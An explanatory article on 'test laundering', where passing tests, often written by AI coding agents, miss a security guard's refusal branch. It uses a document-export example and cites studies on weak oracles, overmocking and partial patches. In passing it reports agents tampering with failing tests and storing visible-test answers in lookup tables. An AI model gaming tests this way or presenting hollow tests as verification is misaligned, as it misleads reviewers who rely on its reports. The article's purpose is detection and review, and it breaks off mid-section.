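# Test laundering in AI-generated test suites: how passing tests leave protected code paths unchecked, and how to detect it

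## What a passing test shows and what it can leave unchecked

Test laundering occurs when passing tests make a change to a program look verified although they do not exercise or check the protected path it affects. A protected path is a route through a program on which a security or safety check must hold, such as the steps from a user's request for a document to the program returning or refusing it. The term does not imply intent. A programmer in a hurry can cause test laundering, and so can a coding agent, an AI system that edits a codebase, runs it and often writes the tests for its own changes. The phrase is a descriptive label, and searches found no paper that uses it. Practitioners' closest terms are "test theater" and "assertion laundering".

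### Tests, oracles and guards

A software test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and checks the result. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines testing broadly: "To test is to stimulate a system and observe its response." The stimulus is the input plus anything else that can affect the outcome, such as who is logged in and what the database contains. The oracle is the part of the test that decides whether it passes or fails. In most tests, it is an assertion, a line stating what some result must be. Developers collect tests into a suite and run it whenever someone proposes a change. If every test passes, the testing tool displays a green mark, and many teams will not merge a change (add it to the main program) without one.

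Some tests replace part of the program with a mock, a stand-in that returns prearranged answers. Mocks are common and often sensible, since a test of an invoicing program should not charge a real credit card. But the code that a mock replaces does not run, so the test cannot show whether that code works.

A guard is code that decides whether to allow an action, such as a check that the person requesting a document owns it. Ordinary, valid input takes the happy path, where the guard allows the action. If the guard denies the action, the program takes the refusal branch. A protected path includes both, because a guard has to be able to refuse requests in order to protect anything.

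### A small example: exporting documents

Consider a program that stores documents for many users. A coding agent receives the task of adding a bulk export and writes this function:

```python
def export_many(user, ids, fmt="pdf"):
    if fmt not in FORMATS:
        raise ValueError(fmt)
    out = []
    for i in ids:
        doc = store.get(i)
        if may_read(user, doc):
            out.append(render(doc, fmt))
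    return out
```

The function takes a user, a list of document numbers and a file format, which defaults to PDF. The first two lines of the body raise a `ValueError` if the format is unknown. Otherwise, the function starts an empty list, fetches each document in turn and calls the guard, `may_read`. If the guard allows access, the function converts the document and adds it to the list. It leaves out any document the user may not read, without raising an error. The last line returns the list.

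The guard was in the program before the agent arrived:

```python
def may_read(user, doc):
    return user.role == "admin" or (doc.owner_id == user.id and not doc.locked)
```

An administrator may read everything. Anyone else may read a document only if they own it and it is not locked.

The agent also writes three tests that run the real guard, without a mock. Alice, the owner in T1, is an ordinary user.

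| Test | What it does | What its oracle requires |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Alice exports one unlocked document of her own | The result has length 1 |
| T2 | A user exports an empty list in an unknown format | The function raises ValueError |
| T3 | A user exports an empty list in a known format | The result is an empty list |

All three tests pass, as they should, because the code is correct today. They are also useful, since T2 will fail if someone deletes the format check and T1 will fail if the guard starts refusing owners access. Together they run all eight lines of the new function, which a coverage tool would report, but the program doesn't refuse anyone a document in any of them.

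Suppose somebody later rewrites the export for speed and drops the call to `may_read`. Every user can then export every document in the store. The test suite still passes, because Alice still gets her one document, the unknown format still raises its error, and the empty list still comes back empty.

The formal definitions of Barr and colleagues help show how little the three passes establish. They treat an oracle D as a partial function that maps a sequence of stimuli and responses to true or false, but may have no value for some sequences. They also define a ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything D accepts is correct. T1's oracle is not sound because it accepts any list of length 1, including a list that holds one blank page or one document that belongs to someone else. The larger gap is that the oracles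 are partial. T1, T2 and T3 define no verdict for a sequence in which a stranger requests Alice's document.

### Four conditions for exposing a fault

Testers distinguish a fault, which is a mistake in the code, from a failure, which is wrong behaviour that somebody can observe. Many inputs run straight over a fault without producing a failure. Johnson-Matthews (2024), in *Model-driven Test Design*, a university lecture on software testing, lists four conditions that must hold before anyone observes one:

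1. **Reachability.** The test runs the faulty code.
2. **Infection.** The faulty code puts the program into a wrong state, such as a "yes" in memory where there should be a "no".
3. **Propagation.** The wrong state carries through to an output or to the program's final state.
4. **Revealability.** The oracle examines the part of the output that is wrong.

According to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), Li and Offutt added revealability to the older model of reachability, infection and propagation to account for the oracle of an automated test. They did so because an automated test usually examines only certain portions of a program's output, and *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) points out that an oracle will miss a failure in any portion it does not check.

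To see the conditions at work, take one fault and hold it fixed: `may_read` now answers yes to everyone.

T2 and T3 do not satisfy reachability. Both supply an empty list, so the loop never fetches a document and the guard never runs. A test that looks far more like a security test can have the same problem. Suppose a stranger requests Alice's document in an unknown format and the oracle expects an error. The format check raises that error before the program checks who is asking, so the test passes without running the guard. A mock of `may_read` that always allows access would also keep the real guard from running. Published test sets contain cruder cases. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which measures whether AI-written code is secure, rejected the security tests it inherited from an earlier collection. Many of them searched the source text for a keyword or an error message, and some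 never loaded the project. The paper reports that a program could pass such a text search by adding a comment, without fixing its vulnerability.

T1 gets further because it runs the guard. It uses Alice and her own document, and the broken guard allows access, as the healthy one would. The program's memory is the same in both versions, so there is no infection for any oracle to detect, however strict. Functional tests are prone to this gap because they use inputs for which the program is supposed to work. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an agent's repair to code that passed text to the operating system's command line, a well-known security risk. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The repair passed because the available tests contained only benign inputs.

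In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs to reassemble fragmented network messages. All three passed the full public test suite, which checked for correct reassembly but never required a program to reject input. Attacks succeeded against the programs in 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 conclusive attempts. They sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, although the protocol note given to the model contained the overlap rule. In another setting of the experiment, the model wrote a check that dropped messages with overlapping fragments, and attacks succeeded in 0, 2 and 0 of 9 attempts.

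Propagation fails when a later step hides the effect of the fault. Suppose a test sends a stranger's request through the program's web interface and expects an error. The broken guard lets Alice's document into the list, but a later check on download size rejects the reply. The test passes because the request still returns an error. *SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on security problems, contains a similar real case. Changes to a configuration required both the current version number and a fresh one-time code, and the agent left the check on the one-time code broken. A version conflict then produced the expected error, which hid the broken check.

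Finally, a test may set up the right situation but fail to check the result that matters. Suppose a stranger requests Alice's document and the broken guard allows it. If the test asserts only that the function returns a list, it passes even when the list contains Alice's document. Weak oracles of this sort seem to be common in tests written by agents. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests (proposed changes) from five coding agents, and found weak or no explicit oracle signals in 80.2% of them. However, the classifier read only the added lines, so an edited file may already have had good assertions, and the agents date from December 2024 to July 2025. In newly created test files, the share with strong oracles ranged from 18% to 67%, depending on the agent.

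The classification also has a limit in the other direction, as Banik and colleagues acknowledge. It records that a test makes a comparison, but not whether the test compares the right thing. By its definitions, the export suite would rank in the top category because it combines two kinds of strong assertion, a comparison of values and a check for an error, even though the suite would still pass if the guard were removed.

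### Defining test laundering by the missing condition

These conditions allow a more exact definition of test laundering. If every test in a suite lacks at least one of the four conditions for the fault "the guard no longer refuses", the suite passes with or without the guard, and a pass gives no information about the protection. In the export suite, T1 lacks infection, and T2 and T3 lack reachability. The missing condition determines the repair. A test that never reaches the guard needs a different route or fewer mocks, T1 needs a different user, and a test that ignores the list's contents needs a better assertion.

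One test that meets all four conditions is enough to end the laundering for a given fault. For example, a stranger could request Alice's document in a test whose oracle requires an empty list. A suite with that test can still launder a different fault in the same guard. `may_read` also denies Alice access to her own document while it is locked, and the stranger test would still pass if someone deleted `and not doc.locked`.

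In the definition, an affected path is a route whose behaviour a code change can alter, even if the changed lines lie on only part of it. A reviewer who reads the agent's change sees `export_many` and no edit to `may_read`. Yet the new function opens a new route to the documents, and `may_read` is the only protection along it. In one *SecProbe* case, the agent confined file requests to the proper folder, but guests could still read files meant for registered callers. As in the case of the one-time code, the decisive flaw was in an unchanged helper function on the route that the agent had repaired.

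In most of these cases, the code was already unsafe when the tests passed. In the export example, though, the code is right and only the evidence is missing. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports the same situation. A model built three small services from written specifications and wrote its own tests. The researchers then planted faults in reference versions of the services to see which faults those tests would catch. One service stored users' documents. In every run, the model correctly tied two kinds of token to the user: the keys that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and the bookmarks that mark a place in a long list. Its tests never exercised that tie. When the researchers planted faults that tied the tokens to a login session instead, the model's tests missed them in all 10 trials (two faults, five runs each).

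Sion and April call this "incomplete self-evidence", meaning that the builder implements the specification correctly but tests only the part it focused on. The gap was narrow in their study of small services, where the model's tests caught 85.1% of the planted faults on average. But that average is little reassurance if the missed faults involve permissions.

### Neighbouring terms, and two different problems

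Houston (2025), in *The Rise of "Test Theater"*, coined "test theater", by analogy with security theater, for impressive-looking suites that validate the implementation and not the intention behind it. An assistant reads a function, works out what it returns and writes a test confirming that result. Houston objects that such tests are circular, which is only partly true of the export suite. T1 tests a real requirement, that an owner should be able to export her own document, and a person could reasonably have written it before the code existed.

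*The Test the Agent Wrote That Tests Nothing* uses the narrower term "assertion laundering" for a test that computes its expected value with the same helper code as the program under test. Both sides of the comparison then run the same logic, so an error in that logic changes both in the same way. This is one way to lose revealability. Test laundering also includes suites like T1 to T3, whose assertions can fail, but not for the reason that matters.

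*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) uses the term "vacuous pass" for a checking program that reports success without having examined what it was supposed to examine. In a verifier Hill had written, 75 of the 112 places where it could refuse an input could be removed, one at a time, with every test still passing. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "confirmatory self-testing" for agents that write a checker and try it only on solutions the checker already accepts. Their checkers refused valid work, whereas code that has lost a guard accepts what it should refuse. In one case an agent's checker rejected legitimate repairs to files of a certain name, and none of the agent's trial repairs touched such a file. Yin and colleagues add that more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the error. Similarly, testing the export function with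 fifty more owners would leave the refusal branch as unchecked as T1 does.

Test laundering differs from two other problems with agents and tests that attract more attention. In the first, an agent deletes, skips or rewrites a failing test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this "test-oracle tampering" and includes changes to expected outputs and stored reference files. In the second, the agent leaves the tests alone but writes the program to fit them, which the same paper calls "visible-test overfitting". In *SpecBench* (2026), for example, some agents stored the answers to the visible tests in lookup tables, so the program returned the right answers without computing them.

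Reviewers can look for traces of both kinds of conduct, an altered test in one case and suspiciously specific code in the other. Researchers can also provoke such conduct. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models versions of coding tasks in which no honest solution can pass the tests, so any pass implies cheating. It cannot detect test laundering, where the code meets the specification and passes the tests without cheating. A rule against editing existing tests would not catch test laundering either, because the agent in the example edited none.

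*FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding model, includes a rubric that makes a similar distinction. It has separate categories for weakening a test, inserting an instruction to skip one, and special-casing the reported problem. Another category covers a "vacuous self-authored test", whose assertion logically cannot fail. Under the rubric, such a test may be an honest mistake and never counts as cheating on its own. T1, T2 and T3 do not fit even this category because each of them can fail, so a reviewer applying the rubric to the export change would find nothing to mark.

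## Marking the paths that must be protected

A coverage tool counts the lines that tests run. It holds no record of which requests the program ought to refuse, so no measurement can show that a protected path is uncovered until someone has listed the protected paths. Making the list takes four steps:

1. State the security property in words.
2. Find every entry point from which a request can reach the protected data or action.
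3. Find the guard on each route.
4. Write one obligation for acceptance and one for each reason to refuse.

An obligation names a user, a request and the result the program must give. A reviewer can check a test against it.

### From a property to a list of obligations

For the document store, the property might read: "An ordinary user may receive a document only if they own it and it is not locked. An administrator may receive any document." *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026), a system that audits web applications for missing or wrong permission checks, writes such a policy as a relation permitted(u, r), which holds when user u may act on resource r. The property above matches `may_read`, but it should come from a requirement or from a person responsible for the product, because a reviewer who copies it from the guard also copies the guard's mistakes. Perhaps nobody meant administrators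 to read locked documents, and reading `may_read` can't settle that. *ABSENTIA* gives the example of a function that returns any invoice to any logged-in user who supplies its number. This is a serious flaw if each invoice belongs to one account, but it is correct in an application where users share invoices.

The second step covers everything that can cause the program to run code: web addresses, scheduled jobs, command-line tools and messages from other services. The applications that Duarte and colleagues studied had a median of 220 web routes and as many as 999. Their system first maps all the routes and the checks in front of them, then examines one route at a time. It found 19 of 30 published access-control flaws, while an agent using the same model without a map found 3. Two widely used code scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none. The system's reports still require judgement, since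 a second model confirmed only 51% of them.

The third step is to record what each guard checks, because having a guard doesn't mean the path is fully protected. In the invoice example, the route's guard confirms that the caller has logged in but doesn't check whose invoice the caller is requesting.

For the fourth step, `may_read` can refuse an ordinary user either because the user is not the owner or because the document is locked. The one acceptance and these two refusals are the three obligations labelled A1, R1 and R2 below. The last two columns show the result of deleting one of the checks.

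| Request by an ordinary user | Correct result | Ownership check deleted | Lock check deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: the owner requests an unlocked document | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| R1: a stranger requests an unlocked document | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| R2: the owner requests a locked document | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| A stranger requests a locked document | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

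The fourth request is the least useful of the refusals, though it looks like the strictest test. The program has two reasons to refuse it, so it still refuses if either check is removed. The request in a refusal obligation should therefore satisfy every condition except the one under test. The obligation should also state what a refusal looks like. For `export_many`, a refusal is a list that omits the document, not an error.

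T1 meets A1, but no test in the agent's suite meets R1 or R2. A team that depends on administrators having access would add a second acceptance obligation to cover it.

### Tracing routes through the code

In all but small programs, steps two and three require tool support. Three standard program analysis techniques address different parts of the question.

A call graph has a node for each function and an arrow from each function to those it may call. Following the arrows backwards from `store.get` leads to every function that can fetch a document, and eventually to the entry points. If the program also has a page that displays single documents, that page appears as a second route with its own requirements. The graph shows that `export_many` calls `may_read`, but not whether the call comes before or after the program hands over the document.

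One statement dominates another if every route from the entry point to the second passes through the first. In `export_many`, the call to `may_read` dominates the call to `render`, because the function cannot convert a document without first running the guard. The call to `may_read` does not dominate the final `return`, which the function reaches without the guard when the list is empty. That route, which T3 takes, is harmless because an empty list discloses nothing.

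But a guard can dominate an action and still fail to protect it. The program might call `may_read` and ignore the result. Or a rewrite might check only the first document in a request and then export all of them, even though every route to `render` still passes through the guard. A bulk export test can expose this second fault by putting a permitted document first and a forbidden one second in the same request.

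Program slicing would expose that rewrite. A backward slice starts from a value at some point in the program and collects every statement that could affect it, either by supplying data or by deciding whether another statement runs. In the faulty rewrite, the guard's result depends only on the first document number, while the exported content depends on all of them. In the original, the slice from the guard's result includes the user's role and identity, the document's owner and lock, and the code that sets them. A change to the function that unlocks documents can therefore alter what the export releases, even if `export_many` and `may_read` are unchanged. A forward slice collects everything a changed line could influence, which gives a first estimate of the affected paths.

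All three techniques miss connections that are not visible in the code. A program may choose a function by name while it runs, or a web framework may use a configuration file to map URLs to functions. A setting can switch a guard off, and a separate server in front of the application can enforce a check that is not in the application's source. An analysis that follows variables may lose track of a value, such as a document's owner, when it is stored in a database and read back. Static slices also tend to be large, because they include every statement that might matter.

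The remedy is to add the configuration files and the framework's list of registered routes to the analysis. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of servers through which AI systems call external tools, describes a checker built on CodeQL that first finds where tool requests enter the program's logic, even though servers register tools in many different ways. The checker then follows each route and looks for an authorization check that applies to the individual request.

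### Why the changed lines are too narrow a scope

Both reasons to refuse are in `may_read`, outside the agent's change. A reviewer who lists obligations from the changed lines alone would list the unknown format, the empty list and the successful export, and end up with T1, T2 and T3. Diff coverage also leaves out `may_read`, because it measures only the share of a change's added executable lines that the tests run.

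*SecProbe*, the source of the earlier one-time code example, gives some idea of how often agents protect some paths but miss others. Its 353 tasks span six programming languages, and each is a working program with at least three planted vulnerabilities. The agent had to repair them all without being told where they were. Hidden tests then checked ordinary behaviour and tried the attacks. *SecProbe* tested nine models, each with two kinds of agent software, and the best combination fully repaired 28.33% of the programs. In a breakdown of 253 failed attempts, the largest group (96, or 37.9%) had repaired some of the affected functions or paths and left others unprotected. Another 52 had missed an application rule, such as who may perform an action or which values are permitted.

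Besides the file-access and one-time-code cases, the paper reproduces a third in which the decisive flaw remained in an unchanged helper. The agent blocked a well-known attack by restricting the kinds of object the program would rebuild from a saved record. But the helper that checked the numbers in the record still accepted values up to 2^63, although the limit should have been 2^31, and the program stored 2^40. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such flaws are. Only about a third of the 1,285 planted vulnerabilities (436) involved more than one file.

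Agents also tend to make the repair where the symptom appears. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of repairs to C and C++ programs, describes a crash in mruby, a small implementation of Ruby. The compiler packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later, when a different component read them. The agent added a check at the point of the crash, but several other routines read arguments in the same way, and a similar operation on arrays still caused the faulty memory read. On the full benchmark, the top three agents stopped more than 97% of the original attack inputs, but their pass rates fell to 75–82% when the researchers tried several inputs for each flaw, and to roughly half when they also checked that the program still behaved correctly. Memory errors are a different kind of flaw from missing permission checks, but an agent can make the same mistake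 with both by fixing one code path and leaving similar ones unprotected.

The largest set of patches comes from the password-manager company 1Password. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Google Chrome, each with an official repair that touched multiple files, functions or code paths. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each produced 540 patches per vulnerability, 6,480 in all, under varied instructions, some of which were deliberately wrong. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official repair.

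According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the remaining patches fixed the flaw cleanly, and 20.1% fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new one, or did both. Clean fixes rose to 31% when the model had only correct guidance and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong. Mierczuk and colleagues report that the models often addressed only some of the vulnerable code paths. In one of the six programs, Spring AI, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions as code. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the input, which can stop the known attack, but other inputs can still reach the unsafe component.

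These percentages are less reliable than their decimals suggest. The two models graded the patches, and flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique, takes from the paper itself that the automated grades matched the researchers' own review 65.9% of the time. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, relays a later review's objections that some prompts prohibited testing and that the models ran at default reasoning settings. That review found that 86% of the patches it counted blocked the supplied exploit, though it acknowledged that blocking one exploit is not a full repair. The finding about partial coverage is better supported, since even flyingpenguin accepts that models patch the demonstrated path and miss a parallel one that leads to the same bug. The researchers chose vulnerabilities for their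 complexity, so this finding implies little about simple ones.

### Protections that nobody connected

A correct guard can also have no effect because no route runs it. Web applications often put permission checks in middleware, code that the framework runs before the function that handles a request. If nobody has attached the middleware to the new route, a reader will see the guard in the code, but it won't check requests to that route.

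Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, looked for faults of this general kind, in which each piece of code seems valid but the pieces do not fit together. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models, tasks from ten open-source projects and collected 336 outputs. Their analysis builds graphs of each project's calls, routes and settings, among other things, and checks them for contradictions. It found 67 structural failures. Type checkers caught two of these, while tests, security scanners and simple text-pattern rules caught none.

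Most of the 67 findings were unrelated to protection, such as functions that failed to return a promised value and settings that no file declared. The relevant category has 18 findings, but it combines four patterns, including disconnected middleware and permission labels that refer to nonexistent classes, so 18 is an upper limit on the disconnected protections in that category. The analysis treats middleware as disconnected if the application registers it but no route file imports it. Some frameworks run registered middleware everywhere without such an import, so a person has to confirm each case.

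The same study used a separate detector for missing guards, which found none in the 336 outputs or in 43 AI-generated projects from the public web. This is weak evidence that the models rarely omit guards, because the detector can miss many omissions. It compares a route with its siblings and reports it only if at least 90% of a group of four or more share a guard that the route lacks. It also considers only requests that create, change or delete something, so it would not check an export that only reads documents, however many it exposed. Mothukuri and Parizi add that most of the public projects applied login checks to the whole application, which left no differences between routes to detect.

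Each obligation has to name a route, and its test has to start at that route's entry point, because a guard may be disconnected from the route it should protect. Tests that call `may_read` directly could cover A1, R1 and R2 and all pass even if `export_many` never called the guard.

The list also needs upkeep, because any later change can add a route. *NovaFabric* (2026), the documentation of a tool that records what AI agents do, describes one way to enforce this upkeep. The tool keeps a table of routes and the permissions they require, and it refuses every request to a route missing from the table, even from an administrator. A separate test fails the build if any route has no entry. The table does not cover WebSocket routes, which keep a connection open and have their own checks, so those need a separate list. A complete table can also contain a wrong entry. For example, the build test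 would accept `export_many` under a rule that admits any logged-in user.

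## Reading a generated test: the ways it misses the protected path

A reviewer with a list of obligations can take each test in turn and ask which obligation it meets. For R1, in which a stranger requests an unlocked document, a good test is short:

```python
def test_only_the_owner_gets_the_document():
    assert len(export_many(alice, [alice_doc.id])) == 1
    assert export_many(bob, [alice_doc.id]) == []
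```

Alice and Bob are ordinary users, and `alice_doc` is an unlocked document that Alice owns. The second assertion fails if the guard stops refusing strangers. The first assertion is needed because an export function that returned an empty list to everyone would also satisfy the second. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build the software around a coding agent, calls such a result a "vacuous pass", the term Hill used for a checker that reports success without examining anything. The benchmark groups its tests under "positive controls". A control changes only the input or the access route, so that the rule no longer applies and the effect must occur. If the control fails, the tests that depend on it also count as failures.

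Generated tests can fall short of this model in six ways that a reviewer can recognise from the test code.

### Only accepted inputs

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("fmt", ["pdf", "html", "txt"])
def test_export_formats(fmt):
    ids = [alice_doc.id, alice_report.id]
    assert len(export_many(alice, ids, fmt)) == 2
```

This test runs once for each format and exports six documents, each to its owner. It is T1 on a larger scale, and it would export the same six documents if the guard always allowed access. The quickest check is to see which users the setup creates at the top of the test file. If it creates only Alice, no test in the file can send a stranger's request. The reviewer should ask which test requests something the program must refuse, and why the program must refuse it. An unusual input, such as those in T2 and T3, is not enough to make a test meet that requirement.

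Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, measured how often generated tests go beyond the ordinary path through the code. Four models wrote 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods. The researchers scored the 10,329 usable tests with BlindSpotEval, which has one measure for each step of a unit test: supplying an input, running the function and checking the result.

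Boundary-value adequacy measures the share of special input values that the tests supply. For each parameter, the system lists these values based on what the type or the code suggests, such as null, an empty list, zero, a negative number, or a number on either side of a limit in the code.

Control-flow adequacy measures how well the tests check the function's branches. The system makes mutants, copies of the function with one deliberate fault each, and runs the tests on them. Each `if` gets two mutants, one with the condition always true and one with it always false, each worth half a point if the tests detect it. For a catch block, which runs after an error, the block is empty in the mutant.

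Oracle strength measures how well the assertions catch wrong behavior. Its mutants change a returned value or the type of an error in code that the tests reach. The tests get credit only if they detect that change, and an unrelated crash does not count.

The tests supplied true and false in more than 93% of applicable cases, but null in only 34.8%, an empty value in 38.8%, and a negative number in 23.8%. Catch blocks scored 0.100 out of 1, and `default` branches, which handle values that no listed case matches, scored 0.312.

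The rule for `if` shows the gap in the export suite. T1 fails if the condition `may_read(user, doc)` is always false, because Alice gets nothing, but no test fails if it is always true, so the condition scores 0.5. In the study, `if` conditions averaged 0.448. A comparison using PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java, gave 0.927. Shi and colleagues suggest that much of the difference comes from the scoring, since the PIT figure credits a condition if the tests detect any one change to it. Under that scoring, T1 alone would give this condition a full score.

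The study was not designed to measure permission checks. It tested functions in isolation, and none of its eleven kinds of boundary value represents a user who lacks permission. Its analysis could not resolve 29.3% of the arguments in the tests, so it may have missed some boundary values in them. The results show a general bias towards ordinary inputs, which prompting can reduce. GPT-5.4 covered null in 33% of cases when it was only asked for tests, and in 69% when it planned the tests first and was then shown which faults they had missed.

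Agents can test more edge cases than people do and still leave most of them out. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) compared test files from agents' pull requests with files from people's, and found almost twice the variety of edge cases in the agents' files (a score of 0.62 against 0.32). Null inputs were also more frequent in the agents' files, at 13.4% against 8.3%.

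Their analysis searched the test code for a few literal values: `None`, 0, -1, an empty string, and an empty list or dictionary. It would count T3 as an edge-case test because of its empty list, but not a test in which Bob requests Alice's document. It would also miss an edge case stored in a variable. The study reports that neither people nor agents ever tested a negative number. This is probably an artefact, because Python's parser represents -1 as a minus sign applied to 1, and the analysis looked for a single constant.

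Jhanglani and colleagues also found that the agents' tests had a higher risk of flakiness, which means passing on some runs and failing on others with the same code. The rate was 0.41 for agents and 0.30 for people, but it counts constructs that often cause flakiness, such as random values and file access. The paper describes a second stage of repeated runs but gives no confirmed rate from it. Flakiness matters for refusal tests because a team used to rerunning a flaky one may dismiss a genuine failure.

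People have the same happy-path bias. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, describes "positive test bias" as the tendency to test a program with data that fits how it is supposed to work. Programming expertise seems to have no effect on this bias. *How do students test software units?* (2021) describes a university course in which students' tests reached 95.4% coverage on average but detected only 13.6% of the bugs in the class's programs. Almost all the students tested only the default scenario.

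Experienced developers do better, though not consistently. *How Developers Engineer Test Cases* (2021) observed 13 developers at work, 11 of whom tested boundary or exceptional cases. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) found that developers' high-coverage suites still had a 17.5% gap in the behaviours they tested. Errors that a function should raise were among the most common omissions.

### A mock in place of the guard

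```python
@patch("exports.may_read", return_value=True)
def test_bulk_export(guard):
    ids = [alice_doc.id, bob_doc.id]
    assert len(export_many(bob, ids)) == 2
```

The first line replaces the guard with a mock that always allows access. The test then requires the program to give Bob a document that belongs to Alice. A reviewer can recognize this pattern by the guard's name inside a `patch`, but the replacement may be outside the test itself. Python projects often keep shared setup in a file called `conftest.py`, and a mock there can switch off the guard for every test in the folder. The reviewer needs to check whether the real guard runs in this test and, if it doesn't, which other test runs it.

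If another test does, the mock can be legitimate:

```python
@patch("exports.may_read", return_value=False)
def test_export_obeys_the_guard(guard):
    assert export_many(bob, [alice_doc.id]) == []
    guard.assert_called_once_with(bob, alice_doc)
```

This test fails if someone removes the call to `may_read`, ignores its result or passes it the wrong user. It cannot show that `may_read` gives the right result. Separate tests that call `may_read` directly with the requests in A1, R1 and R2 can show that. Together, the two kinds of test cover this route for a single document.

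The last line of the test is a mock assertion, which checks how the program used the mock. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fault that only such an assertion exposes. A payment function should retry after a timeout and stop once the bank approves the charge. The first call times out and the second is approved, but a faulty version calls the bank a third time. Both versions report success, so an ordinary assertion passes on both, but a mock assertion that requires exactly two calls fails on the faulty one.

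Replacing the data can be as misleading as replacing the guard:

```python
def test_stranger_is_refused():
    doc = MagicMock(owner_id=alice.id)
    assert not may_read(bob, doc)
```

This test runs the real guard and appears to meet R1, but it would still pass if someone deleted the ownership check. The test never sets `doc.locked`, and Python's mock library supplies a value for any attribute that a test leaves unset. That value counts as true, so the document is locked, and the guard refuses Bob because of the lock even without the ownership check.

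Hora and Robbes found in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) that agents add mocks somewhat more often than other contributors do. They examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects. Agents added a mock in 36% of their commits that changed tests, compared with 26% for other contributors. Because some projects use mocks more than others, they also compared the two groups within the same project. In projects where agents were most active, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for others, a small effect. The difference was negligible in projects where agents were less active.

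The study identified mocks by names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and did not record what each one replaced, so it counted a mock of a credit-card service the same as a mock of a permission check. The figures therefore justify looking for mocks in an agent's tests, but give little indication of how often agents mock a guard.

A project can give its agents a rule about mocks. Hora and Robbes found about 112,000 instruction files for the agent Claude Code on GitHub, of which 102,000 mentioned tests and 13,000 mentioned mocks. The project browser-use tells agents never to mock anything except the language model, but two of the five agent commits that added mocks there did not seem to fit the exception. A narrower rule would be easier to check in review. It would let a test replace a guard only if the test names another test that runs the real guard.

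Mocks also need to behave like the code they replace. Ning and colleagues removed the mocks from existing tests in 165 tasks and asked models and agents to rebuild them. On the Python tasks, every test passed in 95.9% of the suites completed by one agent, mini-SWE-agent. But its mocks' behaviour scored only 49% for agreement with the reference versions, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing entries. Some mismatches may be harmless alternatives, and the researchers had hidden the real dependencies' code from the agents. Still, the passing tests did not reveal the mismatches. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that controls AI agents, gives a rule that applies directly to guards: a mock has to reject whatever the real code would reject, because otherwise the tests measure only the mock.

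### An expected value computed by the code under test

```python
def test_export_respects_permissions():
    docs = [alice_doc, bob_doc]
    expected = [render(d, "pdf") for d in docs if may_read(alice, d)]
    assert export_many(alice, [d.id for d in docs]) == expected
```

This is the "assertion laundering" pattern from section one. The test includes a forbidden document and compares complete results, so it looks stricter than anything in the agent's suite. It fails if someone removes the guard from `export_many`. But if `may_read` itself allows everyone, Bob's document appears on both sides of the comparison and the test passes.

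A production function on the expected side of an assertion is the thing to look for, and the reviewer should ask where the expected value came from. The repair is to state the policy by hand:

```python
    expected = [render(alice_doc, "pdf")]
```

The call to `render` can stay because a fault in the guard cannot change what `render` returns, though the call would be a problem in a test of `render` itself. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) used an air traffic control simulator to show that this kind of problem depends on which code the test targets. After a repair, one test detected three more faults when faults could be in the code that produced the expected value, but no more when faults were confined to the code the test was written for.

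Canedo's main example concerns aircraft that circle in a holding pattern. The test required the pattern's measured width to be within 6% of the expected width, which it calculated from the aircraft's actual speed using the simulator's own turning-radius function. A deliberate fault reduced that speed from 230 to 200 knots, which multiplied both widths by (200/230)², or about 0.76. Their ratio stayed the same, so the test accepted a pattern that was 24% too narrow, and no input could have made it fail.

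Canedo then calculated the expected width from published procedures instead. With no new assertions, the tests detected 21 of the 46 faults in that part of the simulator, up from 12. When Canedo did the reverse and made a sound test depend on the program's own state, detection fell from 18 of 19 faults to 14. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to other programs, because they come from one system by one author, who used AI models to write both code and tests, and eight of the nine newly detected faults had the same symptom. Of six such dependencies in the test suites, only two had much effect. The cancellation itself follows from the arithmetic, so it does not depend on the sample.

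A sound test can lose its ability to fail when the code around it changes. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) describes a test that compared an automatically generated table with a handwritten one. After the developers deleted the handwritten table, the test compared the generator's output with itself, so its 49 assertions could no longer fail. The developers replaced them with handwritten expected values.

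Handwritten expected values don't catch a fault if the author copies them from the faulty code's output. The risk depends on who writes the tests and what they can see.

### An assertion too weak to fail

```python
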